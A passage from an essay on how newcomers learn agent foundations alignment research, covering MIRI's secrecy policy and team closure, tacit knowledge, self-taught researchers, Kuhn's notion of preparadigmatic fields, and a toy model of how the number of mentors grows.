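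Newcomers also have trouble with ideas that the policy did not cover, such as updateless decision theory, which has been public since 2009. "Logical Induction" has been available in full since 2016. In 2025, a critic told Alex Altair that nearly every explanation of agent foundations was unsatisfying, referring to explanations that anyone could read.

MIRI still released introductory material on agent foundations. "Embedded Agency" and Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points both came out in the autumn of 2018, around the time of the announcement. Someone who started learning the subject in 2019 had better introductory material than someone who started in 2015.

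The policy probably made it harder to learn how to choose problems. Researchers develop that judgement partly by seeing which ideas other people abandon and why, and most of that happened inside MIRI. Its earlier papers had not helped much with this, but a reader could at least follow a question from one paper to the next. After 2018, MIRI published a selection of its work, often chosen for reasons unrelated to what students needed, and the people who chose it said that it didn't represent the whole. This made a mentor inside MIRI more valuable, although the mentor would not have been free to share everything.

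The effect on MIRI's own researchers is harder to judge. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski, who had worked at MIRI for years, wrote that he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, the opposite of what MIRI had predicted, and that he felt somewhat burned out by secret work. He said people at MIRI had always supposed that something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he was never clear what. He still thought that some research, mainly on dangerous AI capabilities, should be secret. This is one person's impression, and he had just lost his job, but he was able to compare the two ways of working. MIRI has never published evidence that its research sped up.

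### MIRI's turn to policy and the end of its team

MIRI spent the next few years looking for a better plan. It stopped publishing its newsletter in July 2022 and resumed with the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), where it announced that its top priority was now to communicate with the public and change government policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

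Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. All seven articles on MIRI's publication list for 2024 and 2025 are about governance, on topics such as how to verify an international agreement.

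In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader asked why an institute that wanted to halt AI development would not support the research that people were supposed to do during the halt. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, though he personally thought the world was better off with the research than without it. He said MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and expected to sponsor more.

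Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking with the team came to think that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. No such organisation existed for some time. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, and it seemed likely that each researcher would have to apply separately. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the team's closure, and then on job and grant applications. He asked readers to support him directly through Patreon.

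Demski also decided to work more openly. He planned to write more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, perhaps publish academic papers, and let the public join some of his research calls. He had already tried this a little and thought it was going well. Newcomers who listen to these calls can hear researchers raise and drop ideas, a process the 2018 policy had kept private.

In 2026 several members of the old team reunited at Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and another research organisation, Timaeus, helped to start. Gillen announced the group in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, listing its members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the non-profit wants strong reasons to expect an extremely capable AI system to be safe before anyone trains it, and is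 investing heavily in using AI to speed up the research.

The team shares some of MIRI's worries. Gillen was concerned that automating alignment research might also make AI more capable, though his best guess was that Resolution would avoid such work. He thinks agent foundations is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and that slowing the development of superintelligence is generally more important. The team's first projects include work on how minds form concepts and on when one agent should trust another. Gillen refers readers to "Embedded Agency" for the reasons behind most of this research. The team will recruit more experienced researchers first and plans to take on interns and junior researchers later.

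## What a mentor supplies and who learned without one

Even if MIRI had published everything it could, newcomers might still have needed to spend time with its researchers, because people often know how to do something without being able to write it down. Sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge, a term they took from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, and one of their best-known examples is building a laser.

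### Laboratories that copied a laser

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it, and kept its success secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version once could build another in a few days.

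Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people there and at five laboratories in North America. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build it from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with the help of unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had built a working laser itself. Four of the twelve links Collins mapped involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built a laser, and they failed.

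Visits often failed too, because the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the recipients could not do. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done the same with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought the recipients could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

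Some of what the papers left out was not tacit and could have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. By 1974 someone had published such details in an article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to build from it began by phoning the authors to check the measurements.

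Collins, who did more than most to show the limits of written instructions, later studied Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses. Scientists elsewhere took about twenty years to repeat the measurements. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he suggested that a small addition to scientists' experimental reports could help others reproduce their findings.

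Collins believed that his argument also applied to theory. Someone who can solve an equation knows that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ballpoint, though no teacher stated this as a rule of algebra. He chose the laser because skill is easier to see in apparatus, and he admitted that the case probably suited his argument unusually well. Surveys had suggested that theorists are not aware of learning much through informal contact. Collins replied that people can learn from a source without noticing it. That may be true, but it makes his view of theorists hard to test with surveys.

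### Mathematicians in conversation

The mathematician William Thurston gave better evidence for a theoretical subject in his 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He wrote that one specialist can often explain the solution of an important problem to another in minutes, while a talk to a group of specialists takes an hour. The same proof fills a paper of 15 or 20 pages, which specialists need hours or days to understand.

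Thurston thought conversation was faster than writing because people draw, gesture and interrupt. The listener's questions show the speaker which step needs the most attention. A writer has to turn ideas into symbols and logic without this help, and the reader then has to turn those back into ideas.

People also learn through conversation how far to trust what they read. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston learned what counts as a proof by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other students. He discovered that experts knew some published theorems were false, and that they relied on other facts that might have no written source. He could get any of these explained by asking. A student with only the papers would have had to find the false theorems without help.

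Early in his career, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that assumed a great deal of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was solving everything. Thurston believed that plenty of interesting questions remained. He attributed much of the departures to his papers being hard to learn from, and some to the lack of credit left for anyone else.

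When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to write down how he actually thought, in notes that he eventually mailed to about 1,200 people every couple of months. Groups around the world ran seminars on them. A typical reader found the notes inspiring but reported that a seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. These readers learned slowly from a text, with one another's help, and most of them did so without Thurston present.

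He gave many talks on the subject and also found that hard, because most of his listeners lacked the background. People who already share a way of thinking can explain a proof to each other in minutes, but a newcomer who meets an expert for an afternoon should not expect the same.

Thurston had a personal stake in the debate, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote his essay without this context. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used as an example work of his whose proof he never published in full. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn suggested that his analysis might fit other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have weaker tools for establishing reliability. If they are right, his analysis may fit agent foundations rather well,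 because the field can check its proofs as strictly as any other part of mathematics but has no comparable way to check whether it is proving the right things.

### What carries over to agent foundations

Collins's laser study is a poor guide for someone who wants only the results of agent foundations, because "Logical Induction" contains its whole proof, while a reader of a laser paper still has to build the laser. The study of foliations is a closer match. It was a young subject with no standard background, and its papers assumed things that few readers knew.

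Most obviously, a mentor can correct mistakes quickly. A student who misunderstands a definition may build on the mistake for months, while someone who knows the subject can often spot it from a single remark. The experienced reader who had missed the correction to updateless decision theory saw the mistake after only a couple of replies in a public comment thread. Students need someone knowledgeable who will answer them, but that person does not have to be their mentor.

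Mentors also know about approaches that people tried and gave up, and can explain why an idea that looked promising ten years ago came to nothing, which published papers seldom do. But a mentor may sincerely warn a student off something that would have worked, just as the laboratory that exaggerated how precise its electrodes had to be was presumably sincere. Experts also may not understand their own failures. Soares could not tell why MIRI's private project had failed, so even a student working beside him could not have learned the reason from him.

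Ambitious students probably want research taste most. One person whom John Wentworth and Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023 estimated that the programme had made him learn more than three times as fast as he would have alone. Without it, he said, he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics, with no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. His estimate comes from a testimonial for the programme, and nobody can observe how fast he would have learned without it. But people who teach themselves do risk studying whatever they already enjoy. He later worked at MIRI, then left to found an advocacy organisation.

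The comparison with lasers fails when it comes to taste. A laser either works or it doesn't, so the laboratories Collins studied could tell who was worth learning from. Nobody has yet produced the theory that agent foundations research is meant to yield. Its experienced researchers have proved theorems and can show a student how they found them, but critics such as Daniel Dewey doubt that they chose the right problems. A student who learns a mentor's taste could learn the mentor's mistakes with it. Collins compared science to learning a language or a culture in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), and people can become fluent in a culture with many false beliefs.

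Finally, a mentor can vouch for someone. In Collins's study, eleven of the twelve links between laboratories rested on earlier dealings or acquaintance, including one case where a scientist had been best man at a wedding. The one laboratory that simply wrote a letter had a shaky relationship with its source at first. Funding for agent foundations could also depend on contacts. MIRI had $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to support a few skilled people while they retrained for alignment work (MIRI 2018). MIRI took no formal applications but invited anyone interested to message Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, who was choosing the candidates. By September it had made two grants. Someone without contacts who had learned just as much from books might never have heard of the money.

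### People who started with the texts

Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody can learn the field without a mentor. She told Will Petillo in an interview that she had always tended to teach herself. She had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a long career in software, mostly in computer vision, when she came across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter about mathematical models of general intelligence. She then found LessWrong, read what people there and at MIRI were writing, and began to post her own ideas. After that she was invited to workshops and other events, and later MIRI offered to pay her, having seen her work.

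Kosoy also had to find her own reasons for caring about the subject. She had read a good deal of Yudkowsky's writing, but the danger only became real to her when she thought about goals and agents as mathematical objects and saw that nothing in the mathematics would make an AI system care about people. Her research programme draws much more on Hutter's theory of ideal agents and the mathematics of machine learning than on MIRI's earlier work on logic and proof. She seems to have used other subjects to fill in much of what MIRI's papers left out.

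Her example refutes the literal claim, although researchers may well have corrected or encouraged her in LessWrong comments before anyone invited her anywhere. If that counts as mentoring, it is available to anyone with an internet connection.

Soares taught himself the mathematics and then met the researchers. He described how he studied in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (January 2014). Between 11 August and 12 December 2013, while working as a programmer at Google, he studied for just under 500 hours. He started seven textbooks and finished five, and later decided that two of the seven had little to do with MIRI's research. He also studied some of MIRI's papers and summarized two. When he couldn't solve an exercise, he put it aside, then tried restating it in his own words. If he was still stuck, he had a clear question to ask on a public mathematics site.

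MIRI invited him to the first two days of a workshop that December and said he could stay longer if things went well. Things did go well, and by the end he had helped Benya Fallenstein discover a result about the tiling problem. MIRI soon made him a research associate, hired him full time about a month later, and made him its executive director fourteen months after that.

Soares is good evidence that someone can learn the mathematics quickly without a teacher. He is weaker evidence that someone can choose problems alone, because his first result came from working with Fallenstein, who already had a problem to work on. He also already had degrees in computer science and economics, had done well in mathematics competitions at school, and had dabbled in type theory and category theory. He says that signalling his competence and drive "to the right people" played a part in his success too.

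Alex Turner decided early in 2018 that somebody needed to solve alignment, and began reading through MIRI's research guide, publishing reviews of the textbooks as he went. In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, written as TurnTrout, he recalls that as a graduate student he had read Soares's posts about self-teaching but missed a few of their key lessons. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), he later tied for first place in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize with Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two of the institute's main theorists.

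That is a remarkable result after roughly a year of study, but Turner's case is weaker evidence than Kosoy's. It is less clear when he first dealt with MIRI's researchers directly. As a graduate student, he could also learn how to do research from his supervisor and colleagues, even if none of them worked on agent foundations. Much of his early research was about stopping AI systems from causing unwanted side effects, which is at the edge of the field.

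Contact with the institute disappointed some people. One early research associate joined hoping to do mathematics on decision theory, but found less of the kind they liked there than they had expected. The associate tried hard to follow the many email discussions about saving the world while working at Google, found them overwhelming, and left the programme later that year.

### MIRI's workshops, fellowships and internships

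If contact with researchers were enough to train theorists, MIRI's programmes should have produced many. From 2015 MIRI ran a summer programme for prospective researchers with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* describes the 2018 programme as free and 18 days long, held in the San Francisco Bay Area. It was meant to improve four skills, including CFAR's techniques and careful reasoning about the foundations of AI.

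The 2019 programme lasted about two weeks. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertised a broad grounding in how MIRI saw AI safety, along with several days in which participants and staff would research open questions together. Colm, who handled applications, said it was aimed more at people interested in the problems of embedded agency. MIRI and CFAR also ran five-day workshops for computer scientists about every two months.

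In 2018 more than 170 people applied for 30 places on the summer programme, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. The fellows finished with a burst of blog posts, one of which argued that a system that learns from human behaviour cannot learn values that humans have not yet learned. MIRI thought that this group had got further into alignment problems than earlier ones and had produced more collaborations.

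Six interns also spent ten weeks at the institute that summer, during which they attended the fellows' programme. They worked mostly on tiling agents, the subject Soares had started with. Three more interns came later in the year. MIRI spent about $170,000 on all nine, or roughly $19,000 each for an average stay of two and a half months.

By May 2019 MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine, had made formal offers to two, and hoped at least one would join by the end of the year. Interns had also produced some research, including several posts on decision theory and part of "Risks from Learned Optimization". Of the people who attended the eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, one joined MIRI full time and four became interns. MIRI thought about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year.

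Wentworth judged the yields of such efforts to be poor, and they do look small if only theorists are counted. But MIRI also wanted engineers, and had raised interns' pay partly to attract them. A participant who became a good engineer at MIRI, or who, like several participants, joined another safety organisation, would count as a success for the programme but add nothing to agent foundations.

The programmes were also short, and thirty people who share 18 days of classes with a few researchers get much less attention than an apprentice would. Physicists who already knew how to build lasers often needed several visits and phone calls to copy one. MIRI's results therefore suggest that a few weeks of contact seldom turn a capable person into a theorist, but they do not show what several years would do.

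Longer contact usually meant moving to California, because of MIRI's rule about living in or near Berkeley. In 2018 MIRI spent more than it had expected on legal help to get visas for staff. Visiting was much easier, because the summer programme was free and MIRI covered all expenses for the computer scientists' workshops. People whose family, job or nationality kept them elsewhere were therefore the most likely to have only brief contact with the research. MIRI has since relaxed the rule for a different subject, governance. In *Announcing*, its governance researchers yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025) offered an eight-week fellowship that people could do remotely after a first week in Berkeley.

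### People missing from the record

Kosoy, Soares and Turner have told their stories partly because they succeeded. Someone who studied the same textbooks for 500 hours and then gave up has much less reason to write about it, and fewer people would read it. The three stories still contradict the literal claim that agent foundations could be learned only through mentorship. But we don't know whether three successes came from five attempts or five hundred, and that matters a great deal to a student deciding whether to try.

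MIRI's reviews also make its mentoring programmes look more productive than they were. The reviews name the fellows and interns who wrote something or took a job, and include little about the rest. MIRI selected its fellows from a large pool that it called extremely strong, so some of those who later did well would probably have done so anyway.

The same problem affects programmes that other organisations run today. An evaluation specialist with no stake in them audited 17 for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and complained that the field was paying for training on a large scale without knowing whether it worked. The specialist also said that organisers could run some kinds of study cheaply after a programme ended, without slowing anything down. MIRI could have run one in 2018, when it accepted 30 applicants and turned away about 140. If it had followed up the strongest applicants it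 rejected and the weakest it accepted, it would have had two groups of similar ability, only one of which had spent the summer with its researchers.

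## The reply that the difficulty lies in preparadigmatic research itself

Some researchers think that nobody can reliably train people in a subject as early in its development as agent foundations. If so, MIRI's programmes may have produced few theorists for reasons that have little to do with MIRI. These researchers call the subject preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and to *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

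Kuhn uses the word "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. It must be impressive enough to win people over from rival approaches and leave them plenty of problems to solve. Before Newton, the study of light had no such model. Some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, some thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and some thought the eye sent something out. Each school concentrated on what it could explain best. Because writers could take nothing for granted, each "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations", and in their books they argued with other schools as much as they described nature.

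The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century, with almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group, who thought of electricity as a fluid that could run through conductors, had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. But their theory gave several of them the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was his most effective argument for his theory, which became the field's first paradigm, although it never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians could then stop arguing about first principles and leave those to the writers of textbooks. Kuhn adds that a field has usually formed its first specialised journals and societies, and claimed a place in the curriculum, at about the time it acquired its first paradigm.

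Kuhn was mostly describing sciences that test theories by observation, and it is less obvious what a paradigm would be in a mathematical field. Alex Altair and Elizabeth discuss the example of Alan Turing in *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*. Mathematicians in the early twentieth century had a rough shared idea of an "effective method", meaning a calculation that a person could actually carry out, and they proposed several formal definitions. Turing's description of an idealised machine convinced them. Within a few years, people had proved that the other definitions were either equivalent to his or narrower. Altair expects that if agent foundations gets a paradigm, it will be because someone publishes a framework and everyone who reads it agrees that it is right. When Elizabeth asked whether the field had reduced anyone's confusion yet, he said it had not. Soares is less pessimistic,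 and values logical induction because he thinks it did reduce confusion.

### Leong's list and Wentworth's reply

Chris Leong was trying to enter the field himself when he listed the obstacles in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* in January 2022, although he was undecided about how important the research was. He wrote that people who fail at MIRI-style research have learned little that another employer wants, whereas those who fail at safety research based on machine learning can take much of what they have learned to a well-paid job in industry. Newcomers to machine learning safety can also start in industry and move across later, or do a master's degree and a PhD, often with a scholarship, and find out along the way whether the work suits them. Leong thought a newcomer to MIRI-style research would probably need savings to live on for 3 to 12 months. Even someone who could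 produce convincing work in three months would need another month or two to get funding.

John Wentworth replied that all this seemed true but that Leong had misdescribed it as a problem with the pipeline for new researchers. In Wentworth's view, nobody knows the right frames (the basic concepts for thinking about the problem) or which skills to teach, and researchers have no shared foundations for communicating their work or standards for judging it. If they just picked some, they would probably pick the wrong ones. There is no PhD in alignment because nobody knows what should go into one. Any credibility a paper earned would probably be fake, because most people doing this research think that most of the others are "going about it all wrong."

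Wentworth also defended the obstacles newcomers face. They have to work out their own path, learn unfamiliar skills and explain how they judge results, all of which he considered central parts of the research. A pipeline that did not require this, he argued, would not select people who are good at it.

His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Nobody knows which concepts, skills, language and standards suit this research.
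2. Standard training, qualifications and publication require agreement about those things.
3. So agent foundations cannot have them yet.
4. The research mainly needs people who can build new frameworks.
5. People who get in without a set path show that they can do this.
6. So an easier path would let in people who are less suited to the work.

Someone could accept that standard training is impossible for now and still think that the present obstacles do more harm than good.

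### How much is unknown

Most insiders would agree that the basic concepts are unsettled, and Altair agrees in *Agent Foundations*. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, people who do real alignment research work in such varied ways that a newcomer cannot ask what the research is like. But Wentworth's claim also covers skills, standards and language, and researchers know more about those than he acknowledges.

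A few months before the exchange with Leong, Wentworth (2021) wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that the necessary technical skills probably mean a graduate-level education. He referred readers to his study guide but warned that nobody knows the right combination of background knowledge. This is a much weaker claim than saying nobody knows what to teach, since a teacher can be unsure whether students need more biology or more economics and still be confident that they need probability theory.

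On standards, Wentworth gave some evidence against his own view in the comments on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had guessed that they would rank grant applications very differently but mostly agree about which ones deserved any money. Money was plentiful at the time, so each would have funded a project that made sense on a plausible view he did not share. They never tested this guess, but if it is right, people who disagree about what is best can still agree on a minimum standard, which is most of what a degree or a journal needs. They can also agree on whether a proof is correct, even if they disagree about whether the theorem matters.

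Academics already use some of the field's language. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had wanted MIRI to set up apprenticeships, pointed out in the discussion of Leong's post that academics do interesting work on decision theory, causal inference, Solomonoff's theory of prediction and much else that the field uses. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, for example, are what mathematicians call Chu spaces. A Chu space is essentially a table in which each row is something one side might do, each column is something the other side might do, and each entry is the result. Anyone who has studied Chu spaces could therefore follow a good deal of Garrabrant's theory without meeting anybody from MIRI. Researchers can share this language before anyone settles whether Chu spaces are the right way to describe agents. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested paying for sabbaticals for prominent academics and scholarships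 for younger people.

Some of the disagreement may also come from where people publish. A commenter who mainly publishes on arXiv had noticed the same mutual disapproval on the forum that Wentworth had, but much less of it in academic-style alignment papers. The commenter said that preparadigmatic research can mean either finding fault with someone else's paradigm or building a useful one, and that forum readers reward the fault-finding much more. Kuhn's history suggests that rival schools would quarrel anyway, and people who write papers may choose less contentious topics. Still, if the commenter is right, newcomers who learn about the field from the forum will think it more divided than it is.

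In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn revised his distinction between early and mature sciences, writing that even the competing schools of an early science have paradigms of their own. As the field matures, it gets a different kind of paradigm, which provides challenging puzzles and assurance that clever people can solve them. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, rejects the label "preparadigmatic" for a neighbouring field that studies the inner workings of neural networks. One commenter agreed with much of his argument but thought it unfortunate that the field had inherited its paradigm from computational research on brains, which has proved very hard.

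If schools have their own paradigms, a newcomer can train in one of them while the field as a whole remains divided. Infra-Bayesianism already has an introductory text and exercises. A student who learns it may find out years later that it was the wrong approach, but so may a student who learns from a mentor.

### Whether training requires agreement

Leong answered Wentworth with the example of philosophy, where people often do not agree on the right frames either. Philosophy courses therefore cover a wide range of views, in the hope that students will find something inspiring even if none of the readings is correct. Kuhn describes philosophy, history and the social sciences similarly. Students in those subjects read original works, see several incompatible solutions to each problem and eventually have to judge for themselves, while physics students may rely on textbooks until their third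 or fourth year of graduate school. Philosophers still have degrees, journals and jobs, so a field can have these without agreement on the right frames.

Wentworth could reply that philosophy still has no paradigm after two thousand years of teaching rival views, and that agent foundations needs one. But he had already conceded that the pipeline could in principle be better and said he was working on it, though he knew of nobody who had ever taught large numbers of people to build paradigms. He now added that he was not arguing against trying. He expected imitations of the usual education and career paths to fail, and wanted strategies designed for people who do not share a framework. A philosophy seminar might well be such a strategy, in which case he and Leong disagreed less than it seemed.

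Another commenter was more optimistic, and argued that if several people had learned to do this, there must be some formula that somebody could write down. That doesn't follow, since many people have written good novels and nobody has found a formula for it. The commenter was more convincing in doubting that readers should have to read a dozen stories and ten analogies to get one vague point.

### What the obstacles select for

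Kuhn gives some support to the idea that an easier path would attract the wrong people. He calls scientific education narrow and rigid, and thinks it is poorly designed to produce people who will easily find a fresh approach. But the sciences that train people this way still get new paradigms, usually from someone young or new to the field.

Leong objected that some of the obstacles have nothing to do with originality and instead select for people who have saved enough money to support themselves or who happen to live near San Francisco. Wentworth's history partly supports this. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, though he thought someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted could do it in a few months. He also warned that social connections take a long time to form, especially for people outside the Bay Area.

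Wentworth recommends the story of a researcher called Steve to more cautious readers. Steve took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, while he had a full-time job and children. This required no savings but took a lot of energy in the evenings. He could not work for an organisation because he did not want to move to another city. After about a year of blogging about his ideas, he applied for a grant, and the fund turned him down. Someone passed his application around, and a few months later he got an offer from elsewhere.

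A simple calculation shows why it matters what an obstacle selects for. Suppose that 1,000 people want to enter the field and 100 of them could build new frameworks. Having to find their own way stops half of those 100 and nine-tenths of the others, leaving 50 people with the ability and 90 without it. This raises the proportion with the ability from 10% to about 36%, as Wentworth would hope. Now suppose that only one in five of those remaining can afford to try, and that savings are unrelated to ability. That leaves 10 people with the ability and 18 without it, so the field loses 40 more of the people it needs while the proportion stays at about 36%.

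Wentworth's argument also has an internal difficulty. Someone who carries on for a year without guidance may be original or just stubborn. If researchers have no shared standards for judging work, they cannot easily tell whether the people who persist are good at building frameworks.

Funders could instead test for the ability they want. Wentworth advises applicants to explain what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. He takes these questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked chemists at Bell Labs why they were not working on the important problems of their field. Wentworth guesses that most people who can answer clearly get funding. The questions would test whether applicants can think for themselves without excluding those who need a salary.

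### Naming problems before a paradigm

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thought people were making too much of the missing paradigm. In 2024 he criticised *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a 2023 dialogue in which mattmacdermott and others discussed how to strengthen the field. Kwa complained that they had talked about mentoring and grants without looking at the technical problems. He thought the hope that newcomers would arrive with completely new agendas showed an unwarranted "level of helplessness", and asked how anyone could be interested in agent foundations without some view about which problems were interesting. His suggestions included working out what it means for an agent to have a goal of limited scope, as people do all the time. One participant agreed with him.

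Kwa also thinks that Wentworth has misread Kuhn. Wentworth had told newcomers to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, as a necessary step towards a paradigm. Kwa replied that a paradigm wins because it solves problems that people with other approaches already consider important, so researchers should find those problems and solve them. Kuhn supports Kwa on this point. He writes that paradigms gain their status by doing better than their rivals on a few problems that the group already recognises as acute, and that Franklin gained support by explaining the Leyden jar.

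If Kwa is right, beginners can learn much more than Wentworth suggests, because someone can tell them what the important problems are and what people have already tried. But MIRI published a list of problems in 2014 and no paradigm has followed. Daniel Dewey's doubts were largely about whether solving those problems would help anyone build safe AI. To follow Kwa's advice, the field would need problems that people like Dewey also want solved.

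### Whether a textbook would come too early

Some people extend the argument to textbooks, since one written too early may teach a generation of beginners to ask the wrong questions. Wentworth thought that having many different frames, with everyone aware that nobody knows which are right, was probably better than having a few that everyone shared. In Kuhn's history, too, textbooks come after a field has reached agreement.

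But Kuhn also describes books that served as textbooks while teaching theories that scientists later gave up. Newton's *Opticks* taught that light consists of particles, and eighteenth-century physicists looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies. In the early nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel laid the basis for the wave theory that replaced Newton's. Kuhn still thinks that a shared framework makes research more effective, and quotes Francis Bacon's remark that truth "emerges more readily from error than from confusion." People who expect dangerous AI within a few decades don't have a century to wait for someone to correct a textbook, or to work without a shared framework.

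Newton had also produced work that most of his field accepted. No one in agent foundations has done so, and researchers who think their colleagues are taking the wrong approach are unlikely to change their minds because of a colleague's textbook. The danger is mainly to beginners, and a textbook could reduce it by presenting rival approaches together, as philosophy courses do. Two editors who planned an online textbook on all of AI safety accepted that they might establish the wrong definitions, and intended to keep revising the chapters. They noted that a textbook on quantum computing had come out in 2000, only six years after Peter Shor published the algorithm that made the subject famous.

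People without a textbook probably don't come up with more varied ideas. Wentworth quotes another researcher, Adam Shimi, who observed that most people who try to go in a new direction end up going in the most obvious one, which everyone else has already tried. A book that described those attempts would give them a better chance of doing something new.

### Finished results

Wentworth's argument works best as an explanation of why the field has no standard training in method. As long as researchers disagree about which frameworks are promising, someone teaching a course can show students several ways to choose among them but cannot tell them which way is right.

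Other obstacles have simpler causes. One is MIRI's decision to publish less, which Leong listed but Wentworth's reply does not mention. The field is also very small. At one conference session on AI safety, Gietelink Oldenziel counted about twelve tables for different topics. Almost all were full, but only two people sat at the agent foundations table. A field with so few people would be short of mentors even if it were a settled branch of mathematics.

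The lack of a paradigm does not justify documenting finished results badly. Wei Dai's 2010 correction to updateless decision theory fixes a definite mistake, whichever theory of agents is eventually accepted, and anyone who understood it could have written a single up-to-date account. In Kuhn's history, the early electricians explained their work from the beginning, in books for anyone interested. Outsiders became unable to follow the research only after electricians agreed on the foundations and began to write for one another. Wentworth's guide to independent research describes clear writing for people with different frames as a central part of the job, and advises putting examples before the general explanation. Researchers without a paradigm therefore have more reason than others to write up their results in full, because they cannot assume that readers already know the background.

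## Building a field that has few mentors and no agreed methods

Few people can show newcomers how to choose problems in agent foundations, so how fast the field can grow depends partly on how many newcomers they can teach at once.

### Growth by apprenticeship

Suppose that each mentor takes *k* learners a year, that a share *p* of the learners become mentors, and that a share *d* of the existing mentors leave. Each mentor then produces *kp* new ones a year, so every year the number of mentors changes by a factor of

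1 + *kp* − *d*.

The values here are invented for illustration. With *k* = 3, *p* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.10, the factor is 1.20, and the number of mentors doubles in about four years. If *p* is 0.03 instead, the factor is 0.99, and the number of mentors shrinks by 1% a year even though each one still teaches three people. The number stays steady when *p* equals *d*/*k*, which here is one learner in thirty.

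The table starts each case with ten mentors.

| Learners per mentor each year | Share who become mentors | Share of mentors who leave each year | New mentors from elsewhere | Mentors after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 10% | None | 62 |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | None | 9 |
| 6 | 3% | 10% | None | 22 |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | None | 15 |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | One a year | 19 |

The last row allows for people such as Vanessa Kosoy, who learned mostly from texts, and for established academics who change subject. One such person joining each year would nearly double a field of ten in a decade, but would hardly affect the size of a field of a thousand.

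The model assumes that learners who become mentors do so the next year. If they needed four more years before they could teach, and none of them dropped out in the meantime, growth in the first case would settle at about 10% a year instead of 20%, and doubling would take about seven years. The break-even share would still be one in thirty. The model also assumes that a mentor with six learners teaches each of them as well as a mentor with three, and that money and suitable applicants never run out. It counts mentors regardless of how good they are. In a field with no agreed standards, a programme could raise *p* just by letting more people call themselves mentors.

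### Training under a mentor

MATS, a programme that places junior researchers with established ones for a few months, is the obvious example of apprenticeship outside MIRI. The researcher who thought John Wentworth and Nate Soares had more than tripled his speed of learning was a participant. By 2023 MATS was combining weekly mentor meetings, a shared curriculum, and separate staff who advised participants when they were stuck. Because these staff provided some of the help, each mentor could take on more people.

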